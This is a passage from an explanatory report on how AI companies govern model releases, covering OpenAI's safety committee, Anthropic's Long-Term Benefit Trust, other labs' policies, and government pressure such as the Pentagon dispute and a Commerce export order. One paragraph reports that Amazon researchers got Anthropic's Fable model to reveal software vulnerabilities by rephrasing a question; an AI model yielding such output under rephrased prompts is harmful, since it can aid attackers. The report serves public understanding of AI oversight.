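| Outside enforcement | Two attorneys general hold commitments from OpenAI | The key contract is secret, so the public cannot tell if OpenAI breaks it |

The foundation's shares give even its most public-spirited directors a reason to hesitate before stopping a release. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 1 percent fall in the company's value would cost the foundation about $2 billion, roughly twice the minimum it planned to spend over a year on causes such as curing diseases. The agreement forbids the committee to consider such losses when it judges a model, but directors who also discuss the foundation's medical grants may find them hard to ignore.

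The lack of protection against removal is a more serious weakness. The agreement named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but did not say how long he would stay. The other directors could replace him with another member of the foundation's board who met the same conditions, without changing the committee's authority. FIFA got rid of Maduro without changing his committee's powers. Giving each member a single fixed term that could be cut short only for proven misconduct would largely fix this weakness.

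The committee already has strong power over releases, so better information would probably help it more than additional power. The foundation could hire a small technical staff who answer only to the committee and can look at test results while the tests are still running. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost about 1 percent of the foundation's planned minimum spending on grants. The Safety Advisory Group could also send its advice, including any dissent, to the committee and management at the same time.

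## Power over board seats: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the arrangements at other labs

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace four of the company's seven directors, but it can't halt a model's release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, under a structure that gives its seven founders a majority of the votes on most questions the trust doesn't control.

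### What the trust and the founders control

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. It owns one "Class T" share, which pays no dividends and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business. The share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing.

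The founders own a "Class F" share through a joint company. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The founders use it to elect the other three directors and decide whether shareholder proposals pass. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven founders can direct the vote. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow the public's. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

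Anthropic gave the trust control of board seats gradually. At first the trust could choose one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, and Anthropic announced that his appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority.

That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the trust had not replaced him by early October. His departure left the board with three trust appointees and three other directors. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

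The trust's power over one of its four seats, that of a "designated" director, is also conditional. When the trust fills that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Listed companies normally need an independent nominating committee, but Nasdaq exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained. This exemption allows Amodei to sit on the committee.

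The fourth seat matters most because it gives the trust a majority. If the founders and the staff both oppose the trust's candidate, the trust can freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against his board in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same. Or they might be harder on their managers, since many joined because they worry about dangerous AI. But in a vote on whether to replace a director over a delayed launch, the value of their shares would also be at stake.

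### Who chooses the trustees and who can end the trust

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to the company's 2023 account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic later added that they do this "in consultation with" the company.

The founders' influence over the trust probably fades faster than the sports bodies' influence over the Court of Arbitration for Sport's council, because Anthropic has no formal vote on new trustees. By October 2026, the only one of the original five trustees who remained was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. Paul Christiano, who had left, was now a member of OpenAI's committee. The newer trustees were Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher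 Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

Trustees serve one-year terms and need only the support of the other trustees to be renewed. Such short terms would be a serious weakness if the company decided on renewals. The weak spot is the consultation with Anthropic, which lets the company argue against a candidate in private.

It is harder to say who could abolish the trust. According to the 2023 account, the trustees could agree on changes with either the board or the other shareholders. A "failsafe" also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a precaution in case a new kind of body turned out badly. It said the required majority would grow as the trust gained seats, but did not say how large it would be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had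 never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

Anthropic's charter partly addresses that objection. In the version that loops examined, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Any way of overruling the trustees would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. It also had not published a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

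The listing may have made the founders' votes necessary for any such change. If the failsafe still exists and counts votes as on ordinary matters, nobody could reach a two-thirds majority without the founders, who would need only a third of the public's votes to reach it. At a threshold of 85 percent, they would need about 70 percent of the public's votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the arrangement is well protected against impatient investors but less so against the people who run the company.

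### The officer, the board and the scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risk and makes one staff member, the responsible scaling officer, answerable for carrying them out. Under the version in force for most of 2025, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before release, they had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust, but did not need approval from either.

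Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must tell the board about any that create a material risk of catastrophe. Complaints about the officer go to a director instead. That route is useful because the officer has been close to management. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in October 2024, and his predecessor, Sam McCandlish, are both among the company's seven founders.

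The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the company can relax a rule when it becomes inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The change may have been sensible, since few companies could stop a skilled employee from stealing a model, but the timing made it look as if Anthropic had loosened the standard so that it could meet it.

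A larger change came in February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to stop training regardless of what competitors did. The original 2023 policy, as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. According to *Time*, Anthropic now promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Kaplan told the magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while others raced ahead.

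He has a point, because a pause by the most careful company could leave the least careful one in front. But a company can nearly always point to a close competitor and say it isn't clearly leading, so the new condition is much easier to avoid than the old one.

The same revision tightened some duties. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some cases, have outsiders review them. According to *The Filing*, on thesythesis.ai, the trust can request such a review. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic also intends to let outside evaluators work within the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The trust has no laboratory of its own, so a review by people who can run tests may be more useful to it than another briefing.

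### A dispute over one release

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a model in three weeks, and an engineer finds that it helps beginners make a dangerous pathogen far more than earlier tests indicated. No dispute over such a finding has become public, so the times below are rough guesses.

1. **Days 1 to 8.** The engineer tells the responsible scaling officer, who has the tests repeated. The second set of results is ambiguous.
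2. **Day 9.** The officer and the chief executive decide that the safeguards are good enough. They inform the board and the trust.
3. **Days 10 to 14.** The board's safety and risk committee asks for a full meeting. Its members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The board could stop the launch, but it votes four to three to go ahead, because one of the trust's appointees sides with the founders' three directors.
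4. **Days 15 to 17.** The trustees meet and remove that appointee. The board is now split three to three. If the tie-break in the old charter still applies, the chief executive decides.
5. **Day 21.** Anthropic launches the model.
6. **Weeks or months later.** The trust finds a new director. If the seat is the designated one, the staff may have to vote. Only then does the trust have a majority that could withdraw the model or dismiss the chief executive.

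The trust could make things worse by acting more forcefully. If it removed all four of its directors on day 15, only the three the founders elect would remain. The trust can use its main power quickly only if it has replacements ready, and Kreps's seat stood empty for five months, which suggests that it doesn't keep any.

Acting late would still help, because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents and can switch a model off. But that could not undo three months of use by people trying to make a weapon.

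The trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described it as able to stop them. According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party, but this requirement does not give the trust a veto. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement even to leave release decisions to the board.

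Two modest changes would help. The trust could keep two vetted people ready to join the board at a day's notice, and it would need nobody's permission to do so, except perhaps for the designated seat. Anthropic could also let three trustees delay a model's release for 30 days. That would give the trust time to use its existing power over board seats without requiring trustees to judge every model.

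### How much the trust can be expected to do

The best argument for the trust is that its members, unlike the founders, gain nothing from a launch. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, which would be worth roughly $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but planning to give money away is another reason to want a high share price, as it is at the OpenAI Foundation.

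The trust also doesn't need to persuade shareholders before it acts. It has its own power over at least three board seats, and a director who knows this may take a safety warning more seriously from the start. Anthropic designed the trust to have this effect. In its 2023 account, it said that the trust would leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and could make sure that leaders had a reason to test models carefully instead of trying to be first to market. If this works, observers will see few dramatic dismissals.

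No public record shows the trust removing a director or opposing management. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise, a change on which it was supposed to consult the trustees. Their advice could have helped show whether the trust is willing to oppose management, but nobody outside knows what it was. The trust could easily publish a short statement whenever the policy changes.

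Some critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about the dangers of AI. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The original five trustees included Christiano, and nobody on the October 2026 list has a comparable technical background. Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on national security, so he can probably follow a technical dispute. But four capable generalists may hesitate to overrule a company full of specialists.

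The opposite complaint is that trustees with no owner above them could do great damage. Fortune (2026) compared such mission boards with the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose political stands led seven American states to pull nearly $1 billion of pension money from its parent company, Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that board members "could do whatever they wanted" and were hard to remove. This is a fair warning about giving such a body wide powers over the business, though it applies less to a trust that can appoint directors but can't tell them how to vote.

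Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's stock market listing to put increasing pressure on the arrangement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The founders' votes stop angry shareholders from replacing the board, but that doesn't help if the founders themselves want to launch.

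### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Research on ordinary companies gives some idea of what happens when directors owe their seats to the person they oversee. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), the economists Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen studied large American companies from 1996 to 2010. For each company and year, they calculated the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office and compared it with how the board treated the chief executive.

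Chief executives were less likely to be dismissed for poor results when more of the directors had joined during their tenure. They were also paid more, though their pay was no more closely tied to performance, and their companies invested more. Many of the newer directors were independent under stock-exchange rules, meaning they had no job or major business with the company, but this made little difference. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive predicted tough oversight better than the usual count of independent directors.

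The study can't show that gratitude or loyalty caused this. Successful chief executives last longer, so more directors join during their tenure, and boards rightly leave them alone. The economists adjusted for tenure and performance, but no statistical adjustment can completely rule out this explanation.

Anthropic would get the worst possible score on a measure that counts directors who joined during the chief executive's tenure. Dario Amodei has run the company since its founding in 2021, so every other director joined with him or after him. Any company still run by its founder would score about the same, which makes the measure useless for comparing such companies. The measure uses the date of appointment as a rough sign of who chose a director, but the trust exists so that people other than the chief executive can choose directors during his tenure. For example, the trustees appointed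 Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, while Amodei was chief executive.

The finding is more worrying for the designated seat. A director whom the trust chose freely has little reason to please the founders, but one who had to get past a committee that includes the president, or win a vote among employees who work for her, might have learned what they want to hear.

### Who has the last word at other companies

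Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have no body like the trust. Each published a policy on dangerous AI capabilities in 2025, and each leaves release decisions to its own managers.

| Company | Who reviews or decides, under its 2025 policy | Who can replace the company's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the response when a model nears a danger threshold | Alphabet's board, where the two Google founders hold just over half the shareholder votes |
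| Microsoft | Senior executives or their delegates make the final decision | A board elected by widely spread shareholders |
| Meta | Senior managers decide after an internal review | A board elected mainly by Mark Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths of the votes |
| xAI | Staff whom the company names as owners of particular risks | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members Google never named. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have given them more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Google DeepMind's present councils consist of Google employees, so they resemble OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

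Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In 2024, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this but later confirmed it. The test was small and caused no known serious harm. But a review board that learns about a release afterwards has the same problem as the trust in the example, and this board couldn't dismiss anyone either.

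Microsoft has the most conventional defence against a reckless chief executive, because no single person controls its board. But its directors answer to shareholders, who are more likely to revolt over a lost market than over a risk to the public.

Musk has the fewest formal limits. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public mission as well as shareholders' interests, but it gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported the following year. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and then went public in a way that concentrated power with Musk, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of a Reuters report. By comparison, even Anthropic's founders need four of seven votes among themselves and can't choose most of the board.

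### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created one well-protected review body, though not for its AI models. The Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, decides whether particular posts on Facebook and Instagram should stay up, and Meta promised to obey those rulings. Meta paid $130 million into a separate trust to fund the board and added $150 million in 2022. It can't withhold that money after a decision it dislikes, but it can decline to add more when the trust runs low.

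Meta's Oversight Board can recommend changes to the company's policies, and Meta must reply but does not have to adopt them. Meta can also change its policies without the board's agreement. On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and transgender people.

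That same day, the board welcomed Meta's rethinking of fact-checking, though one of its leaders, former Danish prime minister Helle Thorning-Schmidt, said publicly that she was worried about the new speech rules. In April, in its first decisions since the announcement, the board criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily" and for not showing that it had assessed their effect on human rights. It also ordered the company to take down three posts that had supported anti-immigrant riots in Britain the previous summer.

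Meta had to remove the three posts, but the new policy still applied to billions of others. The board had money, well-known members and a record of ruling against the company, and it used them about as well as it could, but Meta had kept the larger decision outside the board's remit. An AI company could similarly let a committee block a model but give it no say when managers change the definition of a dangerous model.

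## When governments press AI companies over safety decisions

A government can overrule both a company's managers and its review body. On 24 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth barred it from defence work. No public account of the refusal mentions a vote by Anthropic's board or any role for its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

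### What governments want and how they push

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen a safeguard. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department forced the company to tighten one by restricting access to its two newest models. Governments also press for their national interest, for instance by asking their own testers to concentrate on a rival country's models. This pressure is harder to notice because no safeguard has to change.

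| Lever | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts | Looser |
| Procurement ban | Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems | Looser |
| Compulsion | Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits | Looser |
| Export controls | The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tighter |
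| Investigation | Delaware's and California's reviews of OpenAI's restructuring | Tighter |
| Informal request | Washington asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Tighter |

Informal requests and threats are the easiest of these for a government to use, since an official who makes one doesn't have to give reasons or defend it in court. A threat also puts pressure on companies that only hear about it. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) described the dispute as a sign of how far the Trump administration would go to make big technology companies comply.

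### From demand to blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. While the limits were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

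The limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use, so the dispute was about what the Pentagon would promise.

- **Autumn 2025.** The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.
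- **9 January 2026.** Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.
- **24 February.** He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.
- **26 February.** Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
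- **27 February.** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal designation. His department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. He also objected to surveillance that the law already permits. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that such monitoring "actually isn't illegal" and "was just never useful before the era of AI". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

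Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. That is a reasonable concern, because an officer tracking an incoming missile cannot wait for permission. But if the limits are clear in advance, planners can choose a different tool for that job.

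### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws that send challenges to different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had no power to make defence contractors give up unrelated business with it. The only official justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here", even though the government supposedly suspected the company of sabotage. She stressed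 that the Pentagon could buy its AI from any company it liked.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government and in April refused to suspend the second designation. In their order, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges said Anthropic's refusal prompted Hegseth's decision. But they thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

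On 25 September the same court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk under the 2018 supply-chain law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. It reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, and it rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

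The majority's reasoning is a good justification for not buying Claude, because a military that expects to argue with a supplier about permitted uses has reason to find another. It does much less to justify Hegseth's February announcement, since a caterer on an army base can use Claude to write menus without making weapons less reliable. The formal designation was narrower than the announcement. Amodei pointed out that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

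Other suppliers now have to guess which of their own terms might count as a risk. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA complained that the ruling had widened the definition and left contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, so its alarm is unsurprising. But a company with a safety committee now has to consider whether a restriction the committee wants could lose it federal business.

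On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree, citing its reversal of three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision, so Anthropic entered December excluded from the Pentagon's systems but protected from the wider ban.

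Anthropic might win too late to regain the Pentagon's work. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off them by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Who decided at Anthropic

In its account of the negotiations, the court names two people on Anthropic's side, Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck. Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Michael for three months and announced the refusal himself.

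The trust would have been an obvious body to consult. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and management, and one trustee, Richard Fontaine, is a national security expert. The trust may have given advice in private, but no published rule required Amodei to ask the trustees before keeping or dropping a limit on military use. In February, the directors the trust had chosen were also not yet a majority of the board.

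The dispute is therefore evidence about Anthropic's managers, who held out against a powerful customer. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the $200 million agreement. But that same month, those managers dropped the company's promise to stop training even if competitors did not. A company that relies on its chief executive's convictions will keep the safeguards the chief executive cares about most.

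Refusing also had advantages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amodei's stance was popular with his staff and could help him recruit idealistic engineers. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that some Google and OpenAI employees also supported him in an open letter, warning that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". A limit that employees thought pointless would have been much harder to defend.

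A review body could have strengthened Amodei's position. If Anthropic could drop the two limits only with the trust's consent, he could have told Hegseth truthfully that he had no power to agree by Friday. Economists give the same reason for a government to bind itself with an independent court. Requiring the trust's consent might also have backfired, because an official who can't get agreement from the chief executive may immediately try to compel the company. Officials could also put pressure on the trustees. A trustee who advises the government on national security, as one of Anthropic's does, may not want to lose that role.

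### OpenAI's contract

On the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the Pentagon's threats and suggested that his company had the same red lines. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract and the technical safeguards OpenAI controlled would prevent mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater".

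Days later OpenAI added more explicit language about surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned in March, saying the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy.

OpenAI has not said publicly whether its Safety and Security Committee saw the contract before the company signed it, or whether the company thinks the committee's powers cover military contracts. Paul Nakasone, a committee member who used to run the National Security Agency, would probably have spotted weak wording on surveillance faster than most company lawyers. His long military career might have made him more comfortable with the deal than other members.

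The quick amendment suggests that even a short review before signing would have been useful. A four-member committee can meet by phone the same evening. OpenAI could require the committee's approval for any future agreement that changes what a government may do with its models. That would slow down some harmless contracts, so the rule could exempt those on standard terms.

### An order to hold back

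On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. According to DW, the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline everywhere.

Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells rival models, reportedly prompted the order. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that Amazon's researchers found they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the problem minor and said competing models could do the same thing. Dozens of security executives signed a letter making a similar point. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce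 Department terminated export controls*.

The order took effect far faster than Anthropic's trust could have acted, because the trust would first have had to change the board. That speed would have been valuable if Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had found a serious danger, had overreacted to a competitor's complaint, or was continuing its quarrel with a company it had blacklisted in March. Hegseth encouraged the last interpretation by posting that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

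Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a release. It wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A respected outside review body would help in such a dispute. If one had tested Fable and published its reasons for clearing the model, officials would have had a specific judgment to respond to.

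### Testers who work for ministers

In 2025 Britain and the United States each changed the name and priorities of the public body that tests AI models. In February Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons and would not work on bias or free speech. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left the same month. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

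A narrower remit can be sensible, because attacks on computer networks and help with biological weapons are among the gravest risks and a small body cannot study everything. But in both countries a minister decided what the testers would look for without needing a vote in the legislature, and a minister with that power seldom needs to suppress their findings.

The American center's best-known report of 2025 compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure. The findings may well be right, but because Lutnick promoted them, readers can't tell from the report whether the center could have published the opposite result.

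Neither the American nor the British body has a published right to release findings if a minister objects. The American body is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports and promotes American business. The British one is part of the technology department, which seeks investment from the companies whose models it tests. The British institute did publish its unflattering results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is encouraging, but there is no sign that any British minister wanted to stop it.

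A government can interfere with a safety report in ways that don't look like censorship. Suppose the British testers find a serious flaw in a model ten days before its launch, while its developer is negotiating to build a £2 billion data centre in the north of England. The minister's office asks for two weeks to check the report's wording. The wording does need checking, so the testers agree, and their report comes out four days after customers start using the model.

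Britain has already addressed a similar problem in economics. Its Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's budget plans, has a legal duty to publish forecasts, and ministers cannot tell it what to conclude. Parliament could give the AI Security Institute the same independence and a similar duty to publish its findings, except for details that would help attackers.

Such a law would protect the reports better than the people who write them. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The bureau kept publishing, but her successors know that they too could be dismissed after releasing weak figures.

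### A committee without a regulator behind it

In autumn 2026 the White House wanted AI companies to police themselves, according to Koch's article on OpenAI's dismissals. In December 2025 Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

Self-regulation makes internal bodies more important but also more exposed to pressure. If the law requires every developer to pass the same test and OpenAI's committee asks for a four-week delay, competitors face similar delays, and managers who ignore the committee have to fear a regulator. Without such a law, every week of delay may send customers to a competitor, and the committee alone gets the blame. The June order showed that the White House has not left companies entirely to themselves. A committee can't count on the government's support, and the government may still overrule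 it without warning.

Anti-doping officials have more protection against any single government. WADA has many funders besides the United States, and it adopted the host-country rule over American objections while the United States was withholding its dues. An American AI company has no group of other governments that can outvote the US government, which is also its customer, controls its exports and can investigate it. Anthropic's main protection was the courts, which have so far given it half of what it asked for.

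### Should an elected government be able to overrule a committee?

Neither Amodei nor the members of a safety committee are elected. Michael reportedly argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say on how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

This is a serious objection to private safeguards on public decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can dismiss a company's trustees. A company whose models were far better than anyone else's could make national policy by editing its terms of service. Amodei accepts much of this. He told CBS that private companies could not keep deciding such questions in the long run, and he wanted Congress to set the limits.

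But Anthropic was refusing to sell something, which is weaker than a veto as long as the buyer has alternatives. When Pfizer announced in 2016 that it would stop its drugs from being used in executions, American states seeking to carry out lawful death sentences had to look for alternatives, and nobody declared Pfizer a threat to national security. The Pentagon also had other models to choose from. If only one company could supply a tool the country badly needed, the case for forcing it to sell would be much stronger.

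Elected officials also disagreed. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, called the designation part of a "dangerous, punitive overreach" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth’s Designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to permit every lawful use. According to Lawfare, even Trump's order to all federal agencies had no apparent basis in statute. A deadline from one cabinet member has less democratic authority than an act of Congress, or than an order with published reasons that a company can appeal.

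It should also matter whether the government wants to tighten a safeguard or loosen it. When officials hold back a model that a committee has approved, the company loses money, as Anthropic did for almost three weeks in June, but when they force through a use that a committee has refused, other people bear a risk that the reviewers considered too high. Governments could reasonably be allowed to tighten a safeguard at once and explain within days, but need legislation to remove one. Legislation might be too slow in a war, so Congress could allow a temporary order that expires unless it votes to extend it.

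Under such a law, a committee could still publish its objection, leaving out military secrets, before the government overruled it, so that voters and legislators would know what risk officials had chosen to accept. In the disputes of 2026, neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee is known to have published a statement.

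## Courts, attorneys general and outside evaluators that can back up a review body

An athlete who loses at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) can appeal only to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, which seldom reviews whether the arbitrators were right. Since 2023, three rulings by European courts have required judges to examine arbitrators' decisions more closely. No court routinely reviews the decisions of an AI company's safety committee. But two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises about its committee, regulators in California and Brussels can fine AI companies, and in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on its premises.

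### How little the Swiss court examined

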